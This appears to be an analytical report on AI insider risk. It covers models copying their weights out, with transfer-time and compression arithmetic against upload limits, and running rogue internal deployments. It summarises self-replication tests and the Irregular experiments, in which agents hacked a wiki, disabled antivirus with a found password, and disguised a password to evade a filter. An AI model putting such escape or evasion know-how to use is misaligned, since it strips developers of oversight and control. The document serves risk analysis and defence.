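If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. That figure is probably too high, because copies of a model are likely to get stuck at the same obstacles, so their attempts are not fully independent. If each attempt also has a 2 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is about 87 per cent. One alarm could lead the developer to suspend every copy of the model, whereas a developer that catches one dishonest engineer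 has no reason to dismiss the rest.

Copies do more damage to defences that rely on a second reviewer. RAND's requirement for several people to approve a sensitive action works because it is hard to find two employees who will both betray the company. If an agent's request is reviewed by another copy of the same model, that review may add very little protection. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another. This would help, but a human approver would be safer for the most sensitive permissions.

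Monitoring is the hardest part of the comparison to judge. In an earlier RUSI commentary, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, Martin and Mercer state that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones. In their later paper, they say only that they might be. Their reasons are that an AI insider would work faster than a person, would probably have every known insider case in its training data, and would be strange enough that people might misread its behaviour. These reasons are plausible, but neither piece offers evidence from attempts to detect an AI insider.

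Both pieces also give too little weight to how much a developer can record. An employee can talk to someone in person or use a private phone, but an agent's commands pass through software the developer runs, so the developer can keep a copy of every command and its result. The developer can also test the same model thousands of times before trusting it, which no employer can do with a job applicant.

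A record is useful only if somebody reads it in time. Google's network records contained evidence of Ding's uploads, but according to the indictment, the company discovered the uploads only after learning in December 2023 that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Organisations may watch their AI agents even less closely than their staff. Pistillo and colleagues found that most American insider-risk rules define an insider as a person, so the monitoring programmes built on them may not cover AI models.

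Even a company that reads its records promptly has this advantage only over the agents it knows about, because a rogue deployment might not send its commands through the software that keeps the records.

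## What a model needs in order to copy its own weights out

To exfiltrate itself, an AI agent has to reach its weights, get them in a usable form, move them off the developer's systems, find outside machines that can run them, and keep the copy running there. The agent already has an account and tools on the developer's systems, which can make reaching the weights trivial. It has neither on the outside hardware, so its inside access does almost nothing to help keep a copy running.

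### Leike's argument

In September 2023 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that the key question about the risk from misalignment was whether a model could steal its own weights. His essay, *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, appeared in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*.

Leike was concerned about developers losing control of their models. A developer can restrict, move or delete a model that runs on its own servers. Once a copy runs on somebody else's, the developer has to ask that server's owner for help, and the owner may refuse or never answer. Leike also thought exfiltration was probably impossible to reverse, because it is hard to find every backup of a file that is so easy to copy. His rule of thumb for the near future was that a developer controls a model if the model is on the developer's servers. A rogue internal deployment is an exception, since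 the copy runs on the developer's hardware but outside its control.

Leike treated self-exfiltration as a new threat, different from theft by outsiders, because there had never been a digital system that hacks itself. When the model is the thief, its skill depends on what the developer has built. Tighter security makes the theft harder, but any model that still succeeds will be more capable, and so able to do more harm. After escaping, the model also has to find replacements for the datacentres and staff that a state would already have.

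The essay describes three ways a model could get its weights out: persuading an employee to copy them, tricking an employee into copying them, or exploiting flaws in the systems that run the model. Leike thought that skill at surviving and spreading on the internet would matter only after the weights had left. He expected surviving and spreading to be easier than getting out, because far more people can do it than could steal the weights from a leading developer. That is a guess based on what is hard for people, which often differs from what is hard for models.

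### Getting hold of the weights

A language model normally cannot read its own weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that it therefore can't copy itself the way a program copies a file. An agent that runs commands can copy its weights only if it has access to a machine that stores them. Inside access matters more at this step than at any later one, because some agents have that access from the start, while the others have to break in.

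The copy also has to be usable. The model needs software that loads the weights and computes replies, and it needs the key if the file is encrypted. Leike thought the software was a minor obstacle, because the model would only have to install and debug a stolen or open-source version. An agent that runs language models as part of its job has probably done this many times. Encryption could be a much bigger problem, because if the developer's systems decrypt the weights only inside protected hardware, an agent could have full use of the model and never get a readable copy.

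### Moving terabytes through a network

Suppose the weights take up 8 terabytes and the copy has to be out within 60 days. Eight terabytes is 8 × 10¹² bytes, and 60 days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the average rate is

8 × 10¹² / 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.5 million bytes a second

This is 1.5 megabytes a second, about as much as two or three high-definition video streams. Whether it would stand out depends on what else the developer sends. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) consider a service with 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text a day. That text comes to about 35 megabytes a second, so the stolen weights would add roughly 4 per cent. If each user also received one image a day, the weights would add less than 0.1 per cent.

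A developer can therefore limit outgoing traffic to what its customers need, which Brown and colleagues call one of the most straightforward and effective defences. They credit a 2024 proposal by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. An attacker's obvious response is to shrink the file. If *S* is the size of the file, *k* is how many times smaller the attacker can make it, and *r* is the rate at which stolen data can leave, the transfer takes

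*T* = *S* / (*k* × *r*)

| Size of the file | At 1.5 megabytes a second | At 0.1 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 terabytes | 60 days | About 2.5 years |
| 500 gigabytes (16 times smaller) | About 4 days | 58 days |
| 80 gigabytes (100 times smaller) | About 14 hours | 9 days |

A 16-fold compression of the file and a 15-fold tightening of the limit almost cancel out. A developer that sets its limit based on the full-size file may let the weights be stolen much faster than it expects.

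Inside access helps only a little with transferring the weights, because the file is the same size for an insider. It might help more if the agent works on a research machine with a looser limit on outgoing traffic than the servers that answer customers. A commenter in *But have the weights left the server*, a LessWrong discussion, says that AI companies restrict outgoing traffic from their inference servers, but gives no source. Outsiders can't easily check how tight the limits are or which machines they cover.

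### How small the file can get

Ordinary compression has to leave a language model fast to run. According to Brown and colleagues, models commonly run at half or even a quarter of their original size, and a quarter is about as far as earlier work could go without losing much quality. Much heavier compression is worthwhile for a thief, because the compressed file doesn't have to run. The thief can expand it later and use computing time to repair the damage.

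The paper's threat model is a state-style intrusion group that has already taken over an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights. The group has nobody in the building to carry out a drive. Since the developer inspects outgoing traffic, the stolen data can leave only within the service's normal output to accounts the group controls. The time this takes, in days, is

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

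*M* is the model's size in bits, and *c* is the fraction left after compression. *E* is the data each user receives in a day, *N* is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and *s* is the share of their traffic that can carry stolen data. If the theft takes *T* days and the developer has a fixed chance *p* of noticing it on any given day, it succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ.

For a model of about GPT-4's size, the paper assumes 3.6 terabytes of weights, up to 200,000 accounts, a usable share of up to a tenth and compression that makes the file 32 times smaller. At the top of those ranges, a text-only service would leak the full file in 6,000 days and the compressed one in about 188. If every user also gets an image a day, compression cuts the time from 118 days to just under four, which is the drop "from months to days" that the paper highlights.

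How much compression improves the attacker's odds depends on how likely the developer is to detect the theft. The paper assumes a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, which would let the 118-day theft succeed about 89 per cent of the time even without compression. With a 1 per cent daily chance, compression would raise the odds from about 31 per cent to 96 per cent. The paper also notes that its formula leaves out the higher chance of detection that comes with more activity.

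These figures are a poor fit for an AI agent acting alone. An agent is unlikely to have 200,000 accounts, and with 2,000, sending the compressed file would take about a year even with images. But an agent on a research machine with ordinary internet access might not need to send the weights through customer traffic at all.

The evidence for extreme compression also does not fully support the claim of 16 to 100 times. On a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), the method cut storage to 1.15 bits per parameter, and the model's score on a standard knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. Models usually use 16 bits per parameter, so this is a reduction of about 14 times, slightly less than the 16 times the paper reports. A model with 7 billion parameters did much worse at about a tenth of its original size, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 per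 cent, but it had far less repair training.

Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that one with 70 billion parameters could perhaps be compressed by as much as 160 times. For that figure, they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. It seems reasonable for a developer to plan for compression of 16 times. A hundred times is possible but hasn't been established for a leading model.

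The repair step also makes compression less useful to a model that is stealing itself. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the repair took a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training, about 0.01 per cent of the original amount. A human thief can do this at leisure, but a model that has sent out a badly damaged copy of itself needs someone or something outside to do it before the copy is much use.

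Besides upload limits, the paper tests three defences:

- Further training can make the weights harder to compress, but it raised the attacker's cost by only 3 to 10 per cent.
- The developer can keep rearranging the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could undo much of this, although recovering a whole model that way looked much harder than recovering one layer.
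- A hidden watermark in the weights can record when and where a copy came from. It is cheap and survived ordinary further training, but the researchers did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

The watermark, the paper's preferred measure, would help a company prove that a rival is using its model or find out which server leaked. It does much less against self-exfiltration, because it works only after the weights have gone and somebody has obtained the copy to examine. Upload limits are a better defence here because they act while the developer can still stop the transfer.

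### Finding hardware and staying on it

Running a leading model takes many expensive chips. An Nvidia H100, a common datacentre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding 8 terabytes of weights takes 100 of them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rental price of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so 100 would cost between $6,000 and $9,600 a day. Compressing the weights heavily for the transfer doesn't reduce this bill, because the thief has to expand the file again to get a good model back. Running the model at a quarter of its original size would cut the number of chips to about 25.

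Inside access gives an AI almost no help with running a copy of itself elsewhere. The AI may know how to set up its own software, but it will not have the developer's chips, electricity or engineers. It needs money or somebody else's hardware, and it has to keep the copy running when a cloud provider suspends an account or the hardware's owner notices an intruder.

Leike thought an escaped model might earn enough to cover its computing bills, possibly through crime. He didn't expect it to keep up with newer models, because that would take huge numbers of chips and world-class research skills. He also thought criminals might steal it. In his view, such an escape would not necessarily be catastrophic, though the model could still do a lot of damage.

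An agent could also avoid the hardware problem by leaving the weights where they are. One commenter in *But have the weights left the server* suggests that the agent's program could run elsewhere and query the developer's servers with stolen credentials. That would not be self-exfiltration, and the developer could cut off access by cancelling the credentials. But even a developer that had proved its weights never left would still have to rule out this kind of access.

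### What tests of self-replication have measured

The best-known tests of these later stages come from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that the UK government's AI Security Institute built. They cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy on it, and keeping that copy in place. In one task the model has to pass the identity checks that financial services require, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

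The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent.

This is a steep rise, but a 60 per cent score does not mean a 60 per cent chance of escape. The institute says the tasks are simplified versions of real actions, and that a real model would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would pass all four about 13 per cent of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to set up a copy and keep it running. So in 2025 models still had trouble with some of the work that Leike expected to be easy.

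Air and colleagues at Palisade Research report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. Ten attempts are generous, since a model with only a 7 per cent chance of passing on each attempt would pass at least once about half the time.

RepliBench scores each skill separately. In May 2026 Palisade published a test of the whole sequence. An agent started on one computer that held a set of model weights and had to break into a second computer through a flaw in a website. It then had to copy over the weights and the software around them, and get the copy to answer queries. Claude and GPT models can't reach their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen, a family of models whose weights are public. The counts for three generations of Claude Opus leave out runs where the model refused the task:

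| Model | Runs | Took control of the second computer | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |

Success rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, and none of the gain came from better hacking. Opus 4 broke into the target every time and then usually failed to move the file or get the software working. On this evidence, the outside part of the operation depends heavily on ordinary system administration, which a hacking test may not measure. (The break-in was easy enough that it couldn't have separated good hackers from very good ones.)

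OpenAI's models also improved, from 0 per cent for GPT-5 to 33 per cent for GPT-5.4. Two Qwen models that copied their own weights scored 19 and 33 per cent. In a separate run, the Qwen model that scored 33 per cent spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It received one instruction at the start and no human help after that.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that they made the task easy. Each target had one simple flaw, no working defences and a stored password that real websites rarely expose. The prompt gave the agent the target's address, and the target already had suitable chips. They think finding and breaking into such machines on the real internet would probably be the main bottleneck. Some successful agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded Qwen's public weights from the internet instead of copying them from their own machine. A model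 with secret weights could not obtain its own weights this way.

The files were also small. The largest Qwen model was about 119 gigabytes, roughly a sixty-seventh the size of the 8-terabyte example. The biggest gap in the Palisade test, as evidence about a leading model's self-exfiltration, is that every run began with the weights on a machine the agent could already read. The test therefore did not measure how hard it is to reach the weights inside a developer. It does give good reason to think that a model that can already read its weights and has a suitable machine to attack could now complete the remaining steps. The newest Claude model in the test dates from February 2026, and current models would probably score higher.

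### Persuading an employee

Two of Leike's three ways out involve an employee, and with either one the model could avoid most of the hacking. A persuaded engineer might even carry a drive out of the building, in which case upload limits would no longer matter.

In one of the five scenarios in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), an AI co-opts a lead security engineer to exfiltrate the weights. The paper breaks persuasion into steps that a developer can try to block. The AI has to discuss the matter with the person, try to persuade them, and succeed. Possible defences include monitoring the conversation, training staff to recognise manipulation, and rewording the AI's messages before anyone reads them.

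The researchers asked eight experts about the scenarios. The typical expert rated four of the five as realistic or very realistic, but the experts disagreed sharply about which were most dangerous. Almost every scenario was the riskiest in one expert's ranking and the least risky in another's. The experts may have disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. Those with low estimates tended to stress how hard it would be for the AI to get past monitoring and keep up the persuasion for a long time, while those with high estimates tended to assume it had already managed both.

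Eight people are too few to establish how likely such an attack is, but the threat is plausible enough that a developer shouldn't rely on one trusted engineer, however good its software defences are. If several people must approve any copy of the weights, the model has to persuade all of them.

### Two halves, two measures

Self-exfiltration is an insider's task until the weights leave the developer's systems and an external operation after that, so no single score can describe a model's chances. Developers need to test the insider stage with the agent's real permissions against their real defences. Leike called for this in 2023, when he wrote that developers should test whether a model could find flaws in the software protecting their own servers and persuade their own engineers. A public benchmark can't do that, and without such a test, estimates of the skill needed depend on the judgement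 of security professionals.

The agent's old permissions hardly matter for the part of the task that happens outside the developer's systems. RepliBench and the Palisade test are the right kind of measure for that part, but they would need larger files, defended targets and a requirement to pay for hardware over weeks or months.

To escape with a working copy, a model must both get its weights out of the developer's systems and run them outside. A developer could therefore base its safety case on whichever step looks harder. Relying on the second step is riskier, because scores on it are rising quickly and a criminal group or government that received the weights could supply the chips, money and repair work itself.

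Developers' formal policies now put less emphasis on whether a model could replicate once its weights are outside. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer lists autonomous replication among the thresholds for one of its main sets of safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. This is defensible if the weights are secure, because replication skills are of little use to a model that can't get its weights out. But it means that protection depends almost entirely on the permissions, upload limits and approvals inside the company.

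## What a model needs in order to run unauthorised copies inside

Upload limits don't stop a rogue internal deployment, because the weights never leave the developer's systems. The model doesn't have to find outside hardware either, since the developer already has the chips, the electricity and the engineers who keep everything working. This route therefore avoids the two hardest parts of self-exfiltration. The model still has to get a copy running without the usual safeguards and, for the copy to last, keep it running while other teams compete for the same chips.

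In Redwood Research's essay on rogue deployments, Shlegeris suggests that internal ones might be a bigger problem than external ones, mostly because he expects simple measures to work well against theft of the weights. Heavy compression makes upload limits somewhat less dependable than he supposed, but he offers no equally simple measure against copies that stay inside. He also thinks the danger depends on how agents access the models they work with, and is probably serious if they do a lot of research with direct access to the weights. It is presumably smaller if they can only send queries through a controlled interface.

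### From a small job to a whole cluster

Shlegeris's examples range from an agent that misuses part of a computing budget it already has to a model that has taken over a datacentre and uses most of its chips without anyone noticing. The skill required changes a great deal along the way. (A cluster is a large group of connected machines that a company manages as one.)

| | Small unapproved job | Persistent deployment | Control of a cluster |
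|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | A copy runs for minutes or hours under permissions the agent already has | Copies keep running for weeks or months despite routine checks | Administrators can no longer stop the copies with ordinary commands |
| Main requirement | Ordinary engineering | Planning and concealment | Top-level hacking |
| What inside access contributes | Nearly everything | A starting point, and knowledge of how the company works | A starting point |
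| How people end it | Cancel the job, if it is still running | Find the copies and cancel them | Cut the power or the network connection |

An agent that already runs models for its work may be able to start a small unapproved job with almost no hacking. Delaney and colleagues expect models that automate AI research to need extensive access to code, training systems and computing power. If such an agent can also read the weights, Shlegeris thinks starting an unmonitored copy might take it twenty lines of simple code. An agent that can only send queries must first get privileged access to the inference service.

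A small job could still matter. Shlegeris imagines a rogue deployment running on ten chips for one hour, and thinks it could take thousands of unrestricted actions in a row while looking for a way to set up something longer-lasting. The largest models would need more chips. Weights of 8 terabytes would take 100 H100s, and running those for an hour would use up the whole compute budget of the training job in another of Shlegeris's examples. If the copy were shrunk to a quarter of its original size, the same budget would last four hours.

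Thousands of actions an hour also looks like too high an estimate for one agent. Two thousand actions one after another would leave 1.8 seconds for each, including time spent waiting for commands to finish. Several agents sharing the copy could reach that total more easily. Even with these corrections, a budget that a busy company might barely notice is enough for a lot of unsupervised work.

However, an unmonitored copy still faces the company's access controls. If the original agent's account couldn't open a system, the copy can't open it with the same account. The small job makes the model less likely to be caught while it tries to gain more access, but it doesn't make the model a better hacker. A model could therefore be capable of starting a small job but never manage anything larger. It might still do harm, for instance by tampering with an important safety experiment. Anthropic assesses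 rogue deployments lasting less than a few days together with that kind of sabotage.

A persistent deployment is harder mainly because people have much more time to notice it. With a 1 per cent daily chance of detection, a copy has a 74 per cent chance of lasting 30 days, about 40 per cent for 90 days, and less than 3 per cent for a year. A slow theft of the weights also runs a daily risk, but only until the file is out. A persistent deployment runs that risk for as long as it exists, and the developer will probably improve its checks in the meantime. However, the days aren't really independent, because a job that passed for ordinary work in its first week may go on passing for it.

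To run unauthorised copies unnoticed for months, a model would need to understand how the company allocates its chips and what its engineers expect to see, and to behave consistently across many separate sessions. Very little of this is hacking, though the model might need a stolen credential to get started. A high score on a hacking test would therefore be almost no evidence of whether it could go undetected for that long.

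To keep administrators from stopping its copies, the model would have to take control of the cluster's systems for assigning jobs, managing accounts and recording activity, and keep control while the people who built those systems tried to get back in. State spies seldom attempt this, because they usually want to copy information without being noticed, and locking the owners out would reveal them at once. The model might not need to break in at first if it already had an account as an agent, but the rest would probably take hacking at least as good as a strong state team's.

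In Shlegeris's most ambitious example, the humans don't notice that they have lost most of their chips. That would require both top-level hacking and excellent concealment. It seems very unlikely at a company that is short of chips, because the missing capacity would delay somebody's project within hours.

### Why Anthropic rated the risk as it did

Anthropic has listed persistent rogue internal deployment as a separate route to harm since Anthropic (2025), its pilot risk report. In its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, the company gives several reasons for thinking each route unlikely to cause major harm, and rates how much reassurance each reason provides. The ratings for the two kinds of rogue deployment look like this:

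| Reason for reassurance | Self-exfiltration | Persistent rogue internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try | Moderate | Weak |
| Success would probably do limited harm | Moderate, because an escaped copy could achieve little | Moderate, because the model would probably not use the copy for harm |
| Monitoring of agents' work | Weak | Weak |
| Other barriers | Weak (security around the weights) | Weak (staff would notice the use of chips) |

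Anthropic rates none of its reasons for reassurance above moderate for any of its six routes. Rogue internal deployment is the only route where it considers the model's lack of inclination weak reassurance, partly because a model might start an unapproved copy just to finish a task, for instance to get around a limit on how fast it can send queries.

Anthropic says Mythos Preview probably couldn't act coherently and covertly over several months. This is the only capability limit Anthropic cites for this route, and it does not cite a lack of hacking ability. The model's weakness in planning and concealment protects the company much better against a persistent deployment than against a small job.

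Monitoring gets a low rating partly because much of it is asynchronous, meaning that software reviews an agent's activity after the event. Anthropic thinks catching a small share of attempts to sabotage research or code may be enough, because staff can then search for similar attempts and undo the damage. But a single successful launch of a rogue deployment could have serious consequences. The company still thought it somewhat likely that its monitoring would catch at least one attempt before an AI used a persistent deployment for further harm. The main remaining danger was harm done quickly, such as stealing the model's weights or tampering with the monitoring itself.

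Anthropic also expects its own staff to notice a rogue copy. Chips that can run a leading model are extremely valuable, and many employees do work that could lead them to investigate unexplained use of them. A program that sends privileged queries to the normal inference service has no chips of its own, so fewer employees would notice it. Anthropic counts on a "moderate" number of them to spot a high volume of this traffic, so a program that sent only a few queries might go unnoticed.

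For this route, Anthropic's overall verdict of "very low" risk depends heavily on the judgement that Mythos Preview wouldn't use a rogue copy for harm. Anthropic gives three other reasons for the verdict, but calls them weak. The company also thought Mythos Preview was better aligned than any earlier model but posed a higher risk because its capabilities had grown. It concluded that safeguards must improve faster as models improve.

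Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates harms the company could reverse from those it could not. It claims that catastrophic harm from irreversible threats in internal use is "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is already known or appears only in particular contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown.

The argument begins with the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to deliberately evade oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic's first stated limitation is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. This limitation is important because a clean monitoring record is reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught a misbehaving model.

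System cards, the documents that accompany a model's release, can rely on earlier assessments. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic notes that it had rated the alignment risk from an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as very low, and that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating a long analysis for every release, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over.

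Outsiders have checked the argument more than the systems it describes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August analysis for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. A review of this kind can find gaps in the reasoning, but it can't establish what an agent's account can do.

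Other developers address the problem in more general terms in their policies. Delaney and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's framework, which gives example safeguards for high-stakes internal uses where a model might undermine human control. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that hold up against both malicious people and misaligned models. Both quotations are commitments about how to manage risk, and neither includes an estimate of how likely a particular model is to set up a rogue internal deployment.

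California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. But the law sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a developer could comply with much less detail than Anthropic gives. This makes companies difficult to compare.

### Agents that went beyond their role

Some experimental evidence supports Anthropic's worry that a model might break a rule just to finish its task. For *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (2026), Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, built a network for a fictional firm called MegaCorp. It gave routine office work to agents based on publicly available models from leading developers. The agents' standing instructions did not mention security or tell them to attack anything.

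In one experiment, a lead agent passed research requests to an analyst agent that could log in to the firm's internal wiki. A user asked when the chief executive would step down and who would take over, but the answer was only in a restricted document. The analyst tried to open it, got an "access denied" message and reported that it couldn't complete the task. The lead agent had instructions not to take no for an answer, so it kept pressing the analyst, and in one run it claimed that the board was furious. The analyst then read the wiki software's source code, found a flaw, used it to pose as an administrator and returned the document's contents.

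Another agent looked after a backup server and downloaded files on request. Someone posing as an ordinary user asked it to download a file that was in fact malware, and the server's antivirus software blocked the download. The agent was likely to stop at this point, but in one run it tried to turn the antivirus software off and lacked permission. It then came across an administrator's password in an unrelated script, used it to turn the software off, and downloaded the file.

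In the third experiment, one agent wrote social media posts and another reviewed them as a safeguard. A malicious user asked for a post containing login details and claimed that management had approved it. The agents refused in most runs. In some, the writer persuaded the reviewer to drop its objections, and when an automatic filter blocked the post, the two agents worked together to disguise the password until the post got through.

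These results show that agents sometimes have the skill to exceed their permissions, and can do so without any long-term plan. It is much less clear how often they would do so in a real company. Irregular doesn't give success rates or name the models. It describes the agents' instructions as standard practice, but telling one agent to be "ruthless" with another about the requirements is surely towards the forceful end of what companies write. In two of the three experiments, a malicious user set the task, so the agents were partly serving a human attacker.

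MegaCorp kept an administrator's password in a file the agent could read, which Irregular itself calls a common bad practice. This is hard to reconcile with Irregular's claim that MegaCorp did everything right by conventional standards. The experiments are better evidence of what happens when an agent under pressure finds a weak spot than of how it would fare in a well-run network.

None of the agents copied itself, ran a model without safeguards or kept anything going after its task ended. The experiments are therefore evidence about small unapproved jobs that require an agent to get past one obstacle with modest skill, but not about anything that has to keep running for months. They still make Anthropic's scenario more plausible. If the obstacle had been a limit on computing time and the agent had had access to model weights, it might have treated running an unapproved copy as another way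 to finish the task.

Irregular mentions two cases outside its own laboratory. In February 2026, a coding agent trying to stop a web server was asked to authenticate and found another way to get full control of the machine. Irregular's source for this case is a Reddit post, so the account deserves some caution. In the other case, a model collected login tokens from its environment, including one that it knew belonged to a different user.

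### Whether the developer can switch it off

Shlegeris thinks rogue deployments on the developer's own hardware may be much harder to prevent than theft of the weights, but easier to shut down reliably, because the developer knows where the datacentre is and can turn off or even destroy the whole thing, though at great expense.

The reply holds if the developer discovers the copy before it does something irreversible, still has access to a control that can stop it, and is willing to accept the downsides of using that control. How easily a developer can meet these conditions depends on the kind of deployment it faces.

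A small job is the easiest to stop, but if it runs for only an hour, it may finish before anyone looks. Staff can rerun an experiment once they discover that the job altered its results, but if the job sent weights to an outside server, switching off the datacentre won't bring them back. In that case, the internal deployment was a step towards an external one, and the developer lost the power to switch the model off when the transfer finished.

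A persistent deployment is hard to shut down because staff may not know which jobs belong to it. They can cancel one suspicious job with little disruption, but if they suspect that there are other copies and can't tell them apart from legitimate work, they may have to stop everything on the affected machines, including services that customers pay for. A manager with ambiguous evidence could easily spend a day asking for more. The model may also have changed code, accounts or training data while it ran, so the same deployment could come back if the developer restarts its systems without checking for such changes.

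The reply is in some ways stronger against a model that controls a whole cluster. Administrators whose commands stop working will know that something is badly wrong, and people can still cut the power. They would need a way to cut it that doesn't rely on the systems the model controls, and somebody on site with the authority to act. A developer can arrange both in advance at modest cost. But the advantage disappears if the model hides its control or has already copied itself elsewhere.

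The developer can switch off the deployments that take the least skill, but only if it notices them. Shlegeris wrote that if agents had full access to the weights and plenty of computing power, having a trusted model check their work would not be enough to rule out rogue internal deployments with confidence. He was unsure how costly it would be to monitor all internal use carefully enough to prevent them.

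Anthropic's monitoring still has gaps. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August report covers an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in an October filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its monitoring does not cover every internal deployment. An agent that the company isn't monitoring doesn't need to set up a rogue copy to escape attention, so it faces no hacking bar at that step.

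## How much hacking skill security professionals think an inside AI needs

Few people have tried to estimate how much hacking skill an AI inside its developer would need. Romeo Dean (2025) did so in *Security Forecast* for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. The scenario follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Dean polled security professionals at workshops and used their answers to estimate how likely an AI would be to take over its developer's servers or copy itself out of them.

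### What Dean counts as success

Dean measures an AI's ability by its hacking horizon. An AI with a ten-hour horizon would succeed at about half of the hacking tasks that take a top five-person professional team ten hours. Dean also requires the AI to be at least as fast or as cheap as the team. A rogue AI using its developer's chips doesn't pay for them, so it might manage longer tasks than its horizon suggests.

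He then defines what the AI might achieve:

- Partial subversion: the AI controls enough computing power to run unmonitored work, and people can't regain control without shutting the computers down entirely. In his summary, Dean also includes cases where people don't know that this is happening.
- Full subversion: the AI controls a whole cluster, including the means of switching it on and off, so people would have to intervene physically to stop it.
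- Self-exfiltration: the AI copies itself to any storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay.

Full subversion is the hardest kind of rogue internal deployment. Partial subversion is closer to a persistent deployment, though a hidden copy that staff could cancel with one command would count as partial subversion only under the looser wording in the summary. Dean treats self-exfiltration as complete once the copy is in storage, so his figures leave out the part of the operation that happens outside the developer.

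### The January 2025 poll

On 23 January 2025, FAR.Labs, an AI safety workspace in Berkeley, organised an online session about an AI that runs automated research in an SL4 datacentre, one secure enough to stop most routine state operations. Participants estimated how long a hacking task the AI would need to be able to complete before it could find flaws in its own server and take root control, the highest level of permission on a machine. They also estimated how long a task it would need to be able to complete before it could copy itself out of the datacentre despite protections against this.

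The results were 271 days for root control and 303 days for self-exfiltration. Dean rounds both to a horizon of about one year, or 3,000 hours (roughly eight hours a day for 365 days).

Ten people took part and Dean gives a response rate of 90 per cent, so probably only nine answered. In another of his polls, 30 participants and the same response rate produced 27 answers. His data contain a single figure for each threshold, not labelled as a mean or a median. If it is a mean, one person could account for most of it. For example, eight answers of 30 days and one of 2,200 days (about six years) would average 271 days.

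The wording also doesn't specify the agent's permissions. "Automated research and experiments" could describe an agent on a machine that stores the weights, or one that can only send queries to a model elsewhere. Two participants who agree on how hard hacking is could give very different answers because they pictured different agents.

Dean treats the threshold for root control as the threshold for partial subversion, but the two are different. An agent might take over the server that runs its commands and find no chips there that can run a large model. Or it might lose root control after an hour, when an engineer reinstalls the machine. A small unapproved job may not even require root control, so we can learn little from the poll about the easiest kind of rogue internal deployment.

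### Person-years inside and outside

The simplest way to compare the polled thresholds with a state operation is to convert both into labour. Five people working for 271 days comes to

5 × 271 / 365 ≈ 3.7 person-years

Dean's 3,000 hours gives a higher figure, because a person who works 2,000 hours a year would need a year and a half to work that long:

5 × 3,000 / 2,000 = 7.5 person-years

The table lists these figures alongside RAND's upper limits for a criminal group (OC3) and a standard state operation (OC4). It shows RAND's "several months" for the criminal group as six months.

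| Task or operation | People | Time | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root control of the AI's own server, at SL4 | 5 | 271 days | 3.7 |
| Self-exfiltration, at SL4 | 5 | 303 days | 4.2 |
| Either, using Dean's conversion | 5 | 3,000 hours | 7.5 |
| OC3 criminal group | 10 | 6 months | 5 |
| OC4 state operation | 100 | 1 year | 100 |

On these figures, the inside task takes between a thirteenth and a twenty-seventh of the labour of an OC4 operation, and about as much as a large criminal operation. The real gap could be wider, because an SL4 datacentre should usually defeat an OC4 attacker. Dean's version of SL4 requires the defences to hold with 95 per cent probability, so even 100 person-years of work from outside would normally fail against a datacentre that met it.

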